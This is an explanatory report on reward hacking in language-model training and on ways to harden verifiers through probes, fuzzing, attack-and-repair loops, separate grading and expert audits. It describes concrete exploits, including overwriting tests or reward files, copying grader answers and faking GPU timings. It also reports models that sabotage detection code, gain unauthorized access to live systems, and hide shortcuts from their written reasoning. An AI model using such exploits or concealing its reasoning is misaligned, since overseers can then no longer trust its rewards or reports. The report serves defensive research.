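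Some models start reinforcement learning already inclined to hack. Gupta and Joshi summarize an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could overwrite the test program. Of 6 models first fine-tuned on data with traces of hacking, 2 hacked, and their true performance collapsed. Of 8 models trained with reinforcement learning alone, 2 hacked, and their performance stopped improving but did not collapse. Hacking peaked at 80 to 90 percent of rollouts. The counts are too small to show that fine-tuning on such data makes hacking more likely, but it may make the effect on performance worse.

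EleutherAI's experiments distinguish a model's ability to hack from its tendency to do so. EleutherAI's test set has about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters barely learned to hack through reinforcement learning unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13.

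When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. The two models were similarly good at finding exploits, but only GPT-OSS had picked up a general habit of hacking without being asked. Most of the training experiments on verifier errors used Qwen models, so they may understate how readily other models learn to hack.

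Early signs of a hack can appear before it becomes frequent. In a later EleutherAI experiment, early-training estimates of how often a model would use each exploit were far too low, but their trend distinguished the exploits that later emerged from those that didn't. EleutherAI has not yet confirmed this in real reinforcement learning runs.

### What a model learns beyond the task

The strongest evidence that hacking can lead to wider misbehavior comes from a study that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They continued training a language model on 99 percent ordinary documents and 1 percent synthetic ones, some of which described ways to hack coding environments. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own models. The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in unrelated tests.

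The Decoder reports that when the researchers asked the model to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehavior. Intelligibberish's *Anthropic's Own Research Shows How AI Learns to Lie and Sabotage* (2026) reports a rate of misaligned behavior, meaning behavior against the developers' aims, of 34 to 70 percent in tasks where the model acted as an agent. The rate for comparison models was below 1 percent.

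The synthetic documents alone did not make the model misbehave. The researchers also saw the wider misbehavior when they described the hacks in the prompt instead. But both versions told the model about the hacks, which ordinary training might not do. Two released Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed no misalignment in the same tests.

What a model learns from reward hacking seems to depend on how the training prompt describes the hack. The Decoder reports that strict instructions against hacking made sabotage and lying more likely, while prompts that framed hacking as acceptable during training made them less likely. One interpretation is that a model rewarded for breaking a rule learns that it is a rule-breaker, while one with permission to hack learns only the hack.

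Attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced it only in part in the UK AI Security Institute paper *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which used environments that were not Anthropic's. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two larger open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, without any preparatory documents.

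Both of the models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained learned to hack, and they also hacked in new environments with a different structure. They pursued reward more than before training, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But neither showed the severe misalignment that Anthropic had reported. The evidence that hacking spreads to other tests is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leads to sabotage or deception. The synthetic documents may have caused the difference in results, but the studies also used different models and environments.

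After standard safety training with chat-style prompts, Anthropic's model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in programming tasks. This supports the view that the misbehavior is limited to settings that resemble the training environment. That is limited reassurance, because coding agents do their real work in such settings.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which a misconfigured test environment gave Claude models internet access, and they then gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. In a separate cybersecurity test that year by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. All these evaluations ran with safeguards deliberately switched off, so the models may have treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

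These incidents don't prove that reward hacking in training caused the behavior. In assessing them, Anthropic reports that its models have improved and hypothesizes, with some supporting evidence, that updated training environments are the reason. The company is now repairing or removing environments that encourage misaligned behavior, and it says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. It has also added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution to its tests, to see whether a model will break the rules. A training task that can't be solved honestly creates the same incentive to break the rules, and if its verifier accepts a solution that does so, training will reinforce that behavior.

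## Testing and hardening a verifier

Builders can find many of a verifier's flaws before training by giving it submissions whose correct scores they already know. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists three properties of a good verifier. First, it enforces only what the instruction asks, so if the instruction names no file format, the verifier accepts any reasonable one. Second, it covers every requirement, so if a task asks for results on a range of inputs, the verifier checks all of them. Third, it resists manipulation. For example, the model can't edit the test inputs or expected outputs.

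Tests for the `median` task don't match the instruction if they call a helper function it doesn't mention, don't cover it if they use only one list of even length, and don't resist manipulation if the model can rewrite them. Reflection found these properties hard to judge from static checks alone, so people and models also reviewed real rollouts.

### Submissions with a known score

The task factory in *K2-Horizon* runs three checks on every task. First, the reference solution must pass. Second, a set of empty, wrong, malformed, truncated and partly correct answers must all score 0. Third, an audit looks for ways to earn full reward without doing the work. The table below lists probe answers of this kind for the `median` task, along with two correct solutions that differ from the reference.

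| Submission | Required reward | What a different reward would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The library, unchanged | 0 | The tests miss the bug, or an earlier repair is still in place. |
| Returns the lower of the two middle numbers | 0 | The tests accept any number close to the median. |
| A file that breaks off halfway through the function | 0 | The verifier counts a crash as a pass. |
| Averages the two middle numbers without sorting first | 0 | The tests contain only sorted lists. |
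| Returns stored answers for the lists in the tests | 0 | The tests use a small, fixed set of lists. |
| Calls `median` from Python's standard library | 1 | The tests demand one particular method. |
| A correct repair with an extra comment | 1 | The verifier compares text instead of behavior. |

*K2-Horizon* added a probe for stored answers after finding verifiers that graded only a fixed sample of cases. On one task, a lookup table with 25 entries earned full reward. In another case, the tests came from a random generator with a known seed, so a model could predict them. For `median`, the verifier could generate new lists for each grading run from a seed the model can't see.

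Builders can also produce probes automatically. *Veritas* (2026) starts from a reference solution recorded as a series of actions. Removing one action or slightly changing one value gives a near-miss that the verifier must reject. Adding something harmless, such as an extra read-only call, gives an equivalent solution that the verifier must accept. If the task is to book a room from two to three o'clock, a solution that books it from two to four is a near-miss, and one that checks the calendar again before making the correct booking is equivalent. The verifier must also give the same verdicts in three separate runs.

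Automatically changing a correct solution does not always make it wrong, and some of Abrich's edits to WorkArena runs left the solution correct. A builder should therefore confirm that each near-miss ends in a wrong state before counting its acceptance as a verifier error.

*GameLogicBench* (2026), a set of programming tasks about game behavior, tests coverage more directly. For each task, the benchmark's builders write faulty solutions that each lack exactly one required capability, and at least one test scenario must catch each of them. A simple solution with common logic errors must also fail. A correct solution must pass with some margin, and so must a second implementation with the same visible behavior. Of roughly 200 task ideas, 122 remained after construction, these checks and a review by a model, and human reviewers admitted 72 of those.

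When a task gives partial credit, a probe's correct score may lie between 0 and 1. *K2-Horizon* includes research tasks in which a model improves a measurement *m* from a baseline *b* toward a target *t*. If higher is better, the reward is

*R* = (*m* − *b*) / (*t* − *b*), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

With a baseline accuracy of 60 percent and a target of 80 percent, a result of 70 percent must earn 0.5 and the unchanged code must earn 0. Measurement noise can give the unchanged code a positive reward. If its measured accuracy varies by 1 point, a lucky run earns 0.05, and GRPO's scaling can turn that small difference into a large advantage.

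### Fuzzing a verifier

Fuzzing means giving a program many deliberately awkward inputs to find where it fails. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fuzzed verifiers for arithmetic answers, tool calls and short Python programs. For each type of task, Ray wrote a faulty and a strict verifier and gave both the same altered answers. An answer that only the faulty verifier accepts points to a missing check.

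Over ten runs, the faulty verifiers accepted 83.2 percent of wrong arithmetic answers, 86.9 percent of wrong tool calls and 55.7 percent of wrong programs. The strict verifiers accepted none. Ray planted the faults, so these rates don't show how common such faults are in practice. The reduction in false positives from each added check is a more useful result.

| Verifier | Share of wrong answers accepted as Ray added checks |
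|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83.3% when it took the first number anywhere; 23.3% with a marked final answer; 23.3% after rejecting contradictory answers; 0% with a tighter numerical tolerance |
| Tool calls | 87.4% when it checked only for required fields; 74.8% with the tool's name; 37.4% with argument values; 24.8% without extra fields; 12.4% without duplicate fields; 0% with an exact format |
| Programs | 55% when it accepted printed text; 26% with correct return values; 0% with hidden tests |

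How much each check removes depends partly on the order, since a later check can remove only what the earlier ones left. A simple search that used only the rewards found a wrong answer that earned reward within two tries in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials, and within four tries in all 100. When Ray optimized answers against the faulty arithmetic verifier, the average reward reached 0.967, although only 15.4 percent of the answers were correct.

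Ray also tested existing software. The mathematics checker `math-verify` accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right value somewhere in the text without marking it as the final answer. Another checker rejected all 60 and accepted all 40 correct answers. The tool-call validator `jsonschema` also rejected every wrong answer, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A fuzzing test therefore needs to include correct answers too and count how many inputs the verifier could parse.

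Reflection based its mathematics verifier on `math-verify` and found that it accepted some wrong answers and rejected some correct ones. Reflection added support for missing notations, such as `sqrt(13)`, and changed how the software interpreted symbolic and numerical answers. It also dropped questions whose reference answer the software couldn't parse, because the verifier would otherwise have compared the answers as text.

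### Agents that look for exploits

Probe answers cover only the mistakes a builder thinks of. For Beam's command-line tasks, Reflection therefore built an adversarial agent that tried to earn full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution. The agent received a list of known kinds of reward hacks and tried different approaches. Reflection discarded every task the agent hacked.

For software tasks, a "verifier-strength judge" listed the requirements in the instruction and starting code before it saw the hidden tests or the reference solution, so that the tests wouldn't influence its view of what the task required. For each requirement, it then looked for a check that would fail if a solution violated that requirement. It also tried to write wrong solutions that would still pass all the checks.

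A gap counted only if a model could discover it without access to the hidden tests. This rule avoids discarding tasks over flaws that no model is likely to find, but it is somewhat optimistic, because a model makes many attempts during training and can stumble on a gap it cannot see.

The audit in *K2-Horizon* checks access more specifically. It checks whether the model can reach the verifier or the expected answer, whether the verifier calculates the expected answer from files the model can edit, and whether the model can write to the tests or to the file that records the reward. The `median` task would have the second flaw if the verifier calculated its expected values with another function from the same library, which the model could change.

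If a task forbids certain tools, the verifier's check for them needs its own adversarial test. Some *K2-Horizon* verifiers searched submissions for the names of forbidden tools, and a small wrapper program written in C got around the search. The pipeline for proof-based tasks also includes a "shortcut probe," which submits a guess or repeats a statement already given in the task. If the verifier accepts that submission, the team tightens or rejects the task.

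### Grading in a separate workspace

The largest class of exploits that the *K2-Horizon* team found came from running the model and the verifier in the same container, where the model had full administrator rights. Better tests could not have prevented these exploits, because the model could replace the Python program that would run the tests, write the reward file in advance, or leave a process running that changed the reward after grading.

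The team took away the model's administrator rights. The verifier now also clears and locks the reward folder and stops any leftover processes, and it gives no reward if any of these steps fails. Later audits found no more exploits of this kind. Reflection went further and moved grading for command-line tasks into a separate runtime, because the earlier setup, where the model and verifier shared a runtime, was generally not robust to hacking.

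With separate grading, the harness copies only the requested files into a fresh container, so a replaced Python program or a hidden process stays behind in the old one. Three kinds of flaw still carry over with the submitted files.

If the harness copies the library's whole folder, the model's edited tests can replace the real ones. If the checks are weak, a submission with stored answers passes in any container. And when the verifier has to run the submitted code, that code can interfere with the verifier from inside. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) gives an example from KernelBench, a set of tasks in which models write fast programs for graphics processors. The verifier measures speed with an ordinary Python function, and submitted code can replace that function with one that always returns zero, which makes every program appear infinitely fast.

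### Repeated attack and repair

Closing these remaining gaps by hand would take too long for thousands of tasks. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested whether a weaker model could repair verifiers well enough to stop stronger models from hacking them. They first asked three leading models to hack 1,860 command-line tasks without seeing the verifiers' code, and the models succeeded on 409 of them (22 percent). One task required a working virtual display. Models passed it with empty software packages, a dummy process, or a script that printed the expected text, and because these hacks were unrelated, blocking one would have left the other two open.

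The method begins with separate grading. The harness runs the reference solution in a throwaway container, records which files it changes, and uses that record to choose which files to copy to the verifier. The method then runs a loop of attack and repair, using GPT-5.6-Luna for most tasks and GPT-5.6-Terra for KernelBench.

In each round, an attacking model gets up to three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task, and it may read the verifier's code. If a judging model confirms a hack, a repairing model changes the verifier, the container or the list of copied files. The repair is accepted only if a reviewing model finds no checks that have become weaker or stricter than the task allows, all known legitimate solutions still pass, and a new solver that hasn't seen the verifier completes the task. The next attack then targets the repaired version, and the process runs for at most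 15 rounds.

Zeng and colleagues tested the result on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, 53 from KernelBench and 155 from SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. Three stronger models attacked each task three times under each condition. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded in the original environment, after separation alone, and after the full loop.

| Tasks and attacking model | Attacks without hints | Attacks with the verifier's code | Honest attempts |
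|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench, GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5 / 19.9 / 7.8 | 82.4 / 89.9 / 49.3 | 90.5 / 91.2 / 92.5 |
| Terminal Bench, Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 / 30.1 / 12.1 | 99.3 / 96.1 / 63.1 | 93.1 / 94.4 / 91.2 |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 / 19.9 / 8.2 | 83.3 / 78.4 / 40.2 | 80.7 / 81.4 / 79.1 |
| KernelBench, GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 95.6 / 96.9 / 62.9 | 95.6 / 98.7 / 96.9 |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 5 | 93.1 / 3.1 / 0.0 | 98.1 / 92.5 / 81.1 | 98.7 / 100.0 / 98.1 |
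| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9 / 1.3 / 1.9 | 64.2 / 74.2 / 44.0 | 92.5 / 92.5 / 90.6 |
| SETA, GPT-5.6-Sol | 69.0 / 46.9 / 20.2 | 80.6 / 86.5 / 66.2 | 94.2 / 91.2 / 90.3 |
| SETA, Claude Opus 5 | 90.1 / 62.8 / 35.1 | 98.9 / 95.1 / 74.2 | 95.3 / 96.3 / 90.3 |
| SETA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2 / 63.2 / 27.5 | 92.9 / 86.7 / 71.8 | 92.5 / 92.5 / 84.5 |

Separation alone reduced the attacks without hints in every case, but it hardly affected models that could read the verifier's code. On KernelBench, separation also moved the speed measurement out of the submitted program's reach, which may explain the especially large drop there. The loop then reduced attacks by models that could read the code too, although most of these attacks still succeeded on SETA.

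Neither kind of attack matches training exactly. A model in training usually can't read the verifier, but it gets far more than three attempts and learns from every reward.

In a third condition, the attackers on Terminal Bench and SETA received descriptions of eight publicly known exploits. Separation cut Claude Opus 5's success rate on Terminal Bench from 95.4 percent to 18.3 percent, and the full loop cut it to 5.2 percent. All eight exploits interfere with programs in a shared container, so separation blocks them almost by design. After separation, the Terminal Bench attackers succeeded less often with the hints than without them, probably because the hints led them to try approaches that no longer worked.

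Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. With the full method, informed attacks by Claude Opus 5 on Terminal Bench succeeded 63.1 percent of the time. That rate rose to 91.2 percent when the attacker in the loop couldn't read the verifier, and to 92.8 percent without separate grading. Showing the verifier's code to the weaker model in the loop thus seems to make up for much of its disadvantage.

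Collecting up to 15 attacks first and then making one repair left the rate at 83.3 percent with the validity checks, or 72.5 percent without them. This version also used much less compute, so its worse result doesn't show how much repetition itself contributes.

A KernelBench task about calculating averages shows why one repair is rarely enough. The attacker first overwrote the stored reference results with zeros. Later it returned correct results when the verifier checked them and zeros when the verifier measured speed. After the repairing model added checks during the speed measurement, the attacker calculated the correct result once and returned the saved copy each time. The next repair supplied new inputs for every run. Three further attacks failed, and the loop classified the verifier as robust. Claude Opus 5 then found another exploit, which moved the calculation to the CPU, where the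 GPU timer didn't count it.

The loop cost an estimated 1.45 dollars per task on Terminal Bench, 1.65 on SETA and 4.42 on KernelBench, excluding some calls to judging models. Builders often charge far more, 200 to 2,000 dollars per task. The Terminal Bench comparison includes only tasks that the weaker model could both solve and hack, so it leaves out harder tasks whose flaws only a stronger model would find. Zeng and colleagues also did not train a model on the repaired environments.

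### Simple restrictions on access

Simpler measures can also work well when models are not deliberately looking for exploits. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models ordinary multi-step tasks that happened to contain shortcuts. One task was to find certain records in a large log. A folder that the task didn't mention contained the grader's list of answers, and the model o3 copied them in two steps. When Thaman made the folder unavailable, o3 solved the task honestly.

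Thaman's full set of measures limited file access, protected the files used for grading, required a strict output format, checked intermediate steps and varied intermediate results at random. Together they reduced the rate of exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. Of the individual measures, protecting the grading files and formats reduced the rate most, by a relative 41.5 percent, followed by limiting file access, which reduced it by 36.9 percent.

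Task success was 83.2 percent before hardening and 82.8 percent after, a difference that chance could explain. The original setup counted copied answers as successes, so success could have fallen by several points if the models had been unable to do the work, but apparently they usually could. Human reviewers agreed with the exploit-detection rules in 94 percent of flagged runs, but the rules may miss new kinds of exploit. Thaman expects diminishing returns from hardening as models learn to find subtler exploits.

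### Judging models as verifiers

Builders can't test a judging model as completely as a short program, because small changes in wording may affect its verdict. Gupta and Joshi report that in up to 77.9 percent of cases, simple text patterns fooled judges that write out their verdict, while judges that only output a score remained robust. In training, a model also hacked a fine-tuned judge that wrote out its verdict, but not one that only output a score.

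Searching for weak points also works on judges. One study in the survey searched a judge's own likely outputs for short pieces of text, which raised the false positive rate above 90 percent for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. That is a worst case, and more realistic additions to an answer fooled judges based on Llama 27.5 to 58 percent of the time and those based on Qwen or Gemma at most 23 percent of the time.

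A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. By one estimate in the survey, nine leading judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

Reflection instead gave its judges fewer chances to make mistakes. A search answer had to follow the words "The answer is:", and an exact match with the reference earned full reward without a judge. Any other answer earned nothing if it was longer than 150 characters or 4.5 times the length of the reference, whichever was greater, because long answers can list several possibilities. The judge graded only the remaining answers, and its instructions included examples of evasive answers to reject.

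### Comparing reward with true reward during training

A verifier that passes these tests before training can still fail later, because the model's answers change. The most direct check is to draw a random sample of accepted rollouts at regular intervals and grade them again with a better method, such as a larger set of tests or an expert's review. At 95 percent confidence, if none of 30 sampled rollouts is wrong, the true share of wrong ones could still be nearly 10 percent. If none of 300 is wrong, the limit falls to about 1 percent. The sample should include every family of tasks, because an overall sample may miss a flaw in a small family.

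An audit early in training can miss problems that appear later. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task in which the training reward and the true reward began to diverge after about 250 steps and were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale by step 500. In a run with a fine-tuned judge, they diverged near step 450. In a third experiment, models settled on an exploit within about 170 steps. An audit at step 100 might have found nothing wrong in any of these runs.

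Builders can also reword accepted answers and have the verifier grade them again. When researchers did this with answers from a model trained with a verifier that scored individual reasoning steps, 43 percent of the gain in reward disappeared. A correct argument should keep its score after rewording, which means much of the gain had come from style.

A sudden rise in the pass rate is another reason to read the rollouts. In an experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small model, researchers left a flaw in a set of programming problems that let the submitted code define its own version of the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09 percent of its answers. After 80 to 100 steps, hacks outnumbered correct answers, and the trained model hacked 79 percent of new problems that had the same flaw. Honest learning can also produce a jump, for instance when a model learns the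 required output format, so a jump alone doesn't prove that the model is hacking.

### Removing the task or withholding the reward

When a builder finds a hack, the safest response is to repair or remove the task. Reflection removed tasks when it noticed new hacks during a training run, and its pool of tasks shrank over time. For software tasks, it also had a judge examine every submission that passed the tests, and gave zero reward to any submission in which the judge found a hack.

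Zero reward works only if the judge catches enough hacks. Suppose that a model solves a task honestly with probability *p*, that an undetected hack always earns 1, and that the judge catches a share *c* of the hacks. Hacking then earns 1 − *c* on average and honest work earns *p*. Training discourages the hack only if

*c* > 1 − *p*.

If the model solves a task honestly 20 percent of the time, the judge has to catch more than 80 percent of hacks, and if the model does so only 2 percent of the time, the judge has to catch more than 98 percent. It is therefore better to remove hard tasks with a known flaw than to rely on a judge.

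Another option is to drop the detected rollouts from the training batch. This is weaker because a dropped rollout no longer pushes the model away from the hack, while undetected hacks still earn full reward.

The researchers who trained Qwen3-4B compared penalizing detected hacks with dropping those rollouts, using three runs per setting. The penalty equaled the reward for a correct solution, so a detected hack earned only a small reward for format. With a perfect detector, penalties kept hacking near zero and dropping the rollouts kept it at 0.9 percent. Both methods also produced models that were better at programming than models trained on the same problems without the flaw. This result surprised the researchers and has no clear explanation yet.

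The difference between penalizing and dropping flagged rollouts was larger with imperfect detectors. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, was right only about half of the time during training but caught 85 to 95 percent of hacks. Penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection, but when the researchers dropped the flagged rollouts, hacking took over in two of three runs. In both cases the model learned less about programming, because the judge also flagged many legitimate solutions. Across all detectors, hacking rose above 20 percent in four runs with dropped rollouts and one with penalties.

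Penalties based on a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity, eliminated hacking even though the probe was right only about 80 percent of the time. A detector with 90 percent accuracy and random errors still left an average hacking rate of 15 percent, because one run failed. The kind of error evidently matters here, as it does for verifiers. In the runs where hacking took over, detectors became about 16 percentage points less accurate during training, and the model may have been learning to avoid them.

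The researchers also tried telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable and removing this instruction afterwards. The results varied widely between runs, and the most protective wording reduced programming performance the most.

### When a penalty reaches the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and hacks often appear there first. In Thaman's benchmark, 72 percent of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit justification. A model can avoid a penalty on such statements by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

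*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 13, 2026) describes an accidental test of this. One training run mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, which would have looked like a great improvement to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

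Builders can still read the model's reasoning to find flaws, as long as they respond by repairing the environment. A judge that withholds reward should base its verdict on the submitted work and the actions taken. Reflection's judge, for instance, examined the submitted code and the verifier. Judging this way may still put some pressure on the reasoning, since the same model produces the reasoning and the work.

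### Stricter checks and correct work

Every added check can reject correct work, and checks written by models to repair a verifier are especially risky. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9 percent of the tests that a language model wrote to close gaps were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

Zeng and colleagues found that skipping the three checks on each repair blocked slightly more attacks but made honest attempts fail much more often. On Terminal Bench, the success rate of informed attacks by Claude Opus 5 was 57.5 percent without the checks and 63.1 percent with them. The success rate of honest attempts was 71.2 percent without the checks and 91.2 percent with them.

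Known solutions catch only some of these mistakes. In an image classification task, one repair shortened the list of files that the harness copied to the verifier, and all 11 known solutions still passed. A new solver then wrote a correct program that failed because it needed `cli_tool.py`, which was no longer on the list. The repairing model put the file back on the list and kept its new checks. Even with such safeguards, Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success on SETA fell by 8 points.

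Hardening can lower the pass rate by making the work harder, even if the verifier still accepts correct solutions. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents in containers with strict security rules. On 82 tasks that remained solvable, success fell from 72.5 to 65.1 percent. About 59 percent of the additional failures were timeouts, and 37 percent were wrong solutions. Successful runs also used 26 percent more tokens. A builder who limits a model's permissions should therefore measure the task's difficulty again and may need to extend the time limit.

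A strict verifier is usually better for tasks that the model rarely solves, where false acceptances do the most damage, while a more lenient one is usually better for easy tasks. But a check that always rejects one legitimate method is harmful at any difficulty, because training teaches the model to avoid that method.

Passing tests can't prove that a verifier has no flaws. *Veritas* certifies only that a verifier separates the candidates its builders made, "not every candidate an agent could produce." Claude Opus 5 had hacked 295 tasks without hints. After Zeng and colleagues' repairs, it failed in all three unhinted attacks on 201 of them. But three attacks would miss an exploit with a 20 percent success rate about half the time, and one with a 1 percent success rate 97 percent of the time. The rarer exploit would still have a 47 percent chance of appearing in a single training group of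 64 rollouts.

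## What expert validation adds and where it fails

A verifier that withstands every attack may still require a wrong answer. Probes and adversarial agents show whether a verifier enforces what its builder believes about the task, but only someone who knows the subject can tell whether the builder is right.

### Five things an expert can vouch for

Suppose a model's task is to write a hospital discharge letter from a patient's file. A doctor who approves this task might be vouching for any of five things, and each needs a different test.

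| What the expert vouches for | How to test it | What automated checks can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer is right. | A second doctor writes the letter without seeing the reference, and a third settles any differences. | The reference and the verifier both use an outdated dose. |
| The instruction suffices. | A doctor works from the instruction alone and notes every assumption. | Hospitals follow different conventions, and the instruction doesn't say which one applies. |
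| The task resembles real work. | Doctors compare the file with real ones, without knowing which file the builder invented. | The file is far tidier than any real one. |
| The rubric rewards what a professional would value. | Doctors rank letters that models wrote, without seeing the rubric's scores. | The rubric gives more weight to layout than to a dangerous drug combination. |
| A person can do it. | A doctor completes the task with the model's files, tools and time limit. | The reference letter contains a fact that the file doesn't. |

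Checking each part of a task separately can miss mismatches between the parts. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes three human checkpoints for its coding tasks: engineers built each environment by hand, experts wrote the problem statement and requirements, and people checked whether the tests were relevant and reliable. The engineers in OpenAI's later audit still judged 34 percent of the public tasks broken. A test and the instructions can each look reasonable alone even when the test requires behavior the instructions don't mention. Someone who attempts the whole task from only those instructions is more likely to notice the mismatch.

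### Errors in questions that experts wrote

Specialists also make mistakes when they write questions, as Ansari, Sun and colleagues found in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). They had physicists audit six benchmarks and matched each problem to someone who worked in its subfield. The auditor first judged the question and its reference answer, then the model's response. Each apparent failure received one label: model error, grader error or benchmark error.

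*Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, published by The News International, reports that only 12 of 250 answers that graders had marked wrong were genuine errors by the model. The model was at fault in 4 of 152 cases from the three benchmarks that drew on existing exercises and exams, which leaves 8 of 98 cases from the three that experts wrote from scratch. The auditors concentrated on questions that a strong model had failed, so these shares are not error rates for whole benchmarks.

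One of the expert-written sets was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions in many fields. Ansari and colleagues excluded questions with a defective statement or reference, and their final set contained 116 of the original 202. GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent. But if the model had earned nothing on the 86 missing questions, removing them would by itself have raised its score to 47.3 × 202/116 = 82.4 percent. The reliability of the higher score therefore depends on whether the right questions were removed.

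CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, gives stronger evidence because the auditors repaired most of the faulty questions instead of dropping them. They repaired 29 and excluded one, so 60 percent of the set needed correction. Typical repairs added a missing boundary condition or stated a convention. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent, and excluding one question can account for little more than one point of that rise.

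An audit like this can miss wrong reference answers. For four of the benchmarks, the auditors reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so they skipped any question where the model gave the same wrong answer as the reference. The auditors also had the model's responses, and a fluent derivation can persuade a reader to accept its conclusion. Solving the problem before reading the response would reduce that risk.

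Other human-made material contains errors at similar rates. Gupta and Joshi cite findings that 11 percent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, were wrong. About 20 percent of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset that marks individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong, were also incorrect. Annotation errors affected 62 percent of a sample of tasks that require turning questions into database queries.

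### How consistently experts judge the same work

Experts also disagree about work with no known errors. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, to review code for three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed AI-written changes alongside 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know the source of any change, and they accepted only 68 percent of the human-written ones.

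With 47 changes, the 95 percent interval runs from about 55 to 81 percent. Some rejections may reflect the setting, since the maintainers reviewed old code without their usual automated checks. They also rated the human changes as 90 percent of the way to acceptance on average, so most disagreements probably concerned final details. For a training reward, this suggests asking experts whether they would accept a solution, and also how close it is to acceptable or which faults would rule it out.

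METR used the 68 percent as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's changes, the adjusted score is 34/68 = 50 percent. After this adjustment, maintainers would still reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject acceptable AI-written changes as often as acceptable human ones.

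Human demonstrations need review as well. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) collected 850 recordings of people completing computer tasks, to test how well models judge such work. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Reviewers then checked whether each recording matched its instruction and had doubts about 462. After arbitration, they kept 135 of these and excluded the other 327 because the doubts remained unresolved.

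More than a third of the human demonstrations were therefore too doubtful to serve as examples of success. Some of the excluded recordings may have been correct, but a builder can't assume that a person who finished a task did it properly. Errors are easy to miss in long recordings. In one 115-step example, the instruction asked for a triangle in a logo, but the person drew a pentagon, then recolored and exported the design as requested.

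Lù and colleagues created failures by swapping the two instructions in each pair, so each recording showed competent work on the wrong request. Reviewers kept all 850. They evidently found it easier to confirm that a recording violated an instruction than that it satisfied every part of one, although the pairs were designed to differ in a way that mattered.

### When the model may know better

An expert's answer is an even weaker standard when the model is better than the expert at the calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from physicists who specialize in the relevant areas. Each problem had to relate to current research and have an answer that was easy to check but hard to guess. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less.

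The team at first scored GPT-6 Astra at nearly 90 percent on 50 unpublished physics problems, according to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026). When the researchers gave the model the human solutions to find out where it had gone wrong, it identified subtle errors in those solutions instead. After the team rechecked the solutions, the score rose to 49 out of 50, so about four verdicts must have changed. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, said that one of the faulty solutions was his.

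Wrong references matter more as models improve. Let *e* be the share of problems with a wrong reference and *a* the model's true accuracy. If the model never happens to give the same wrong answer as the reference, the share of its apparent failures that come from wrong references is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)).

The change in GPT-6 Astra's score suggests that roughly 8 percent of the references are wrong. At that rate, wrong references cause 15 percent of the apparent failures of a model with 50 percent accuracy, 47 percent at 90 percent accuracy and 81 percent at 98 percent accuracy. Reference errors that hardly affect the training of a weak model can therefore cause most of a strong model's apparent failures.

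In such cases, the expert judges between two derivations. This is often easier than producing one, because the two usually agree up to some step, and a separate calculation can show which is right from there. A fair procedure would have the expert solve the problem before seeing any model's answer. If the answers differ, a second expert would compare both derivations without knowing who wrote which. In training, arguments for changing the reference answer should not come from the model being trained, because that would give it influence over its own reward.

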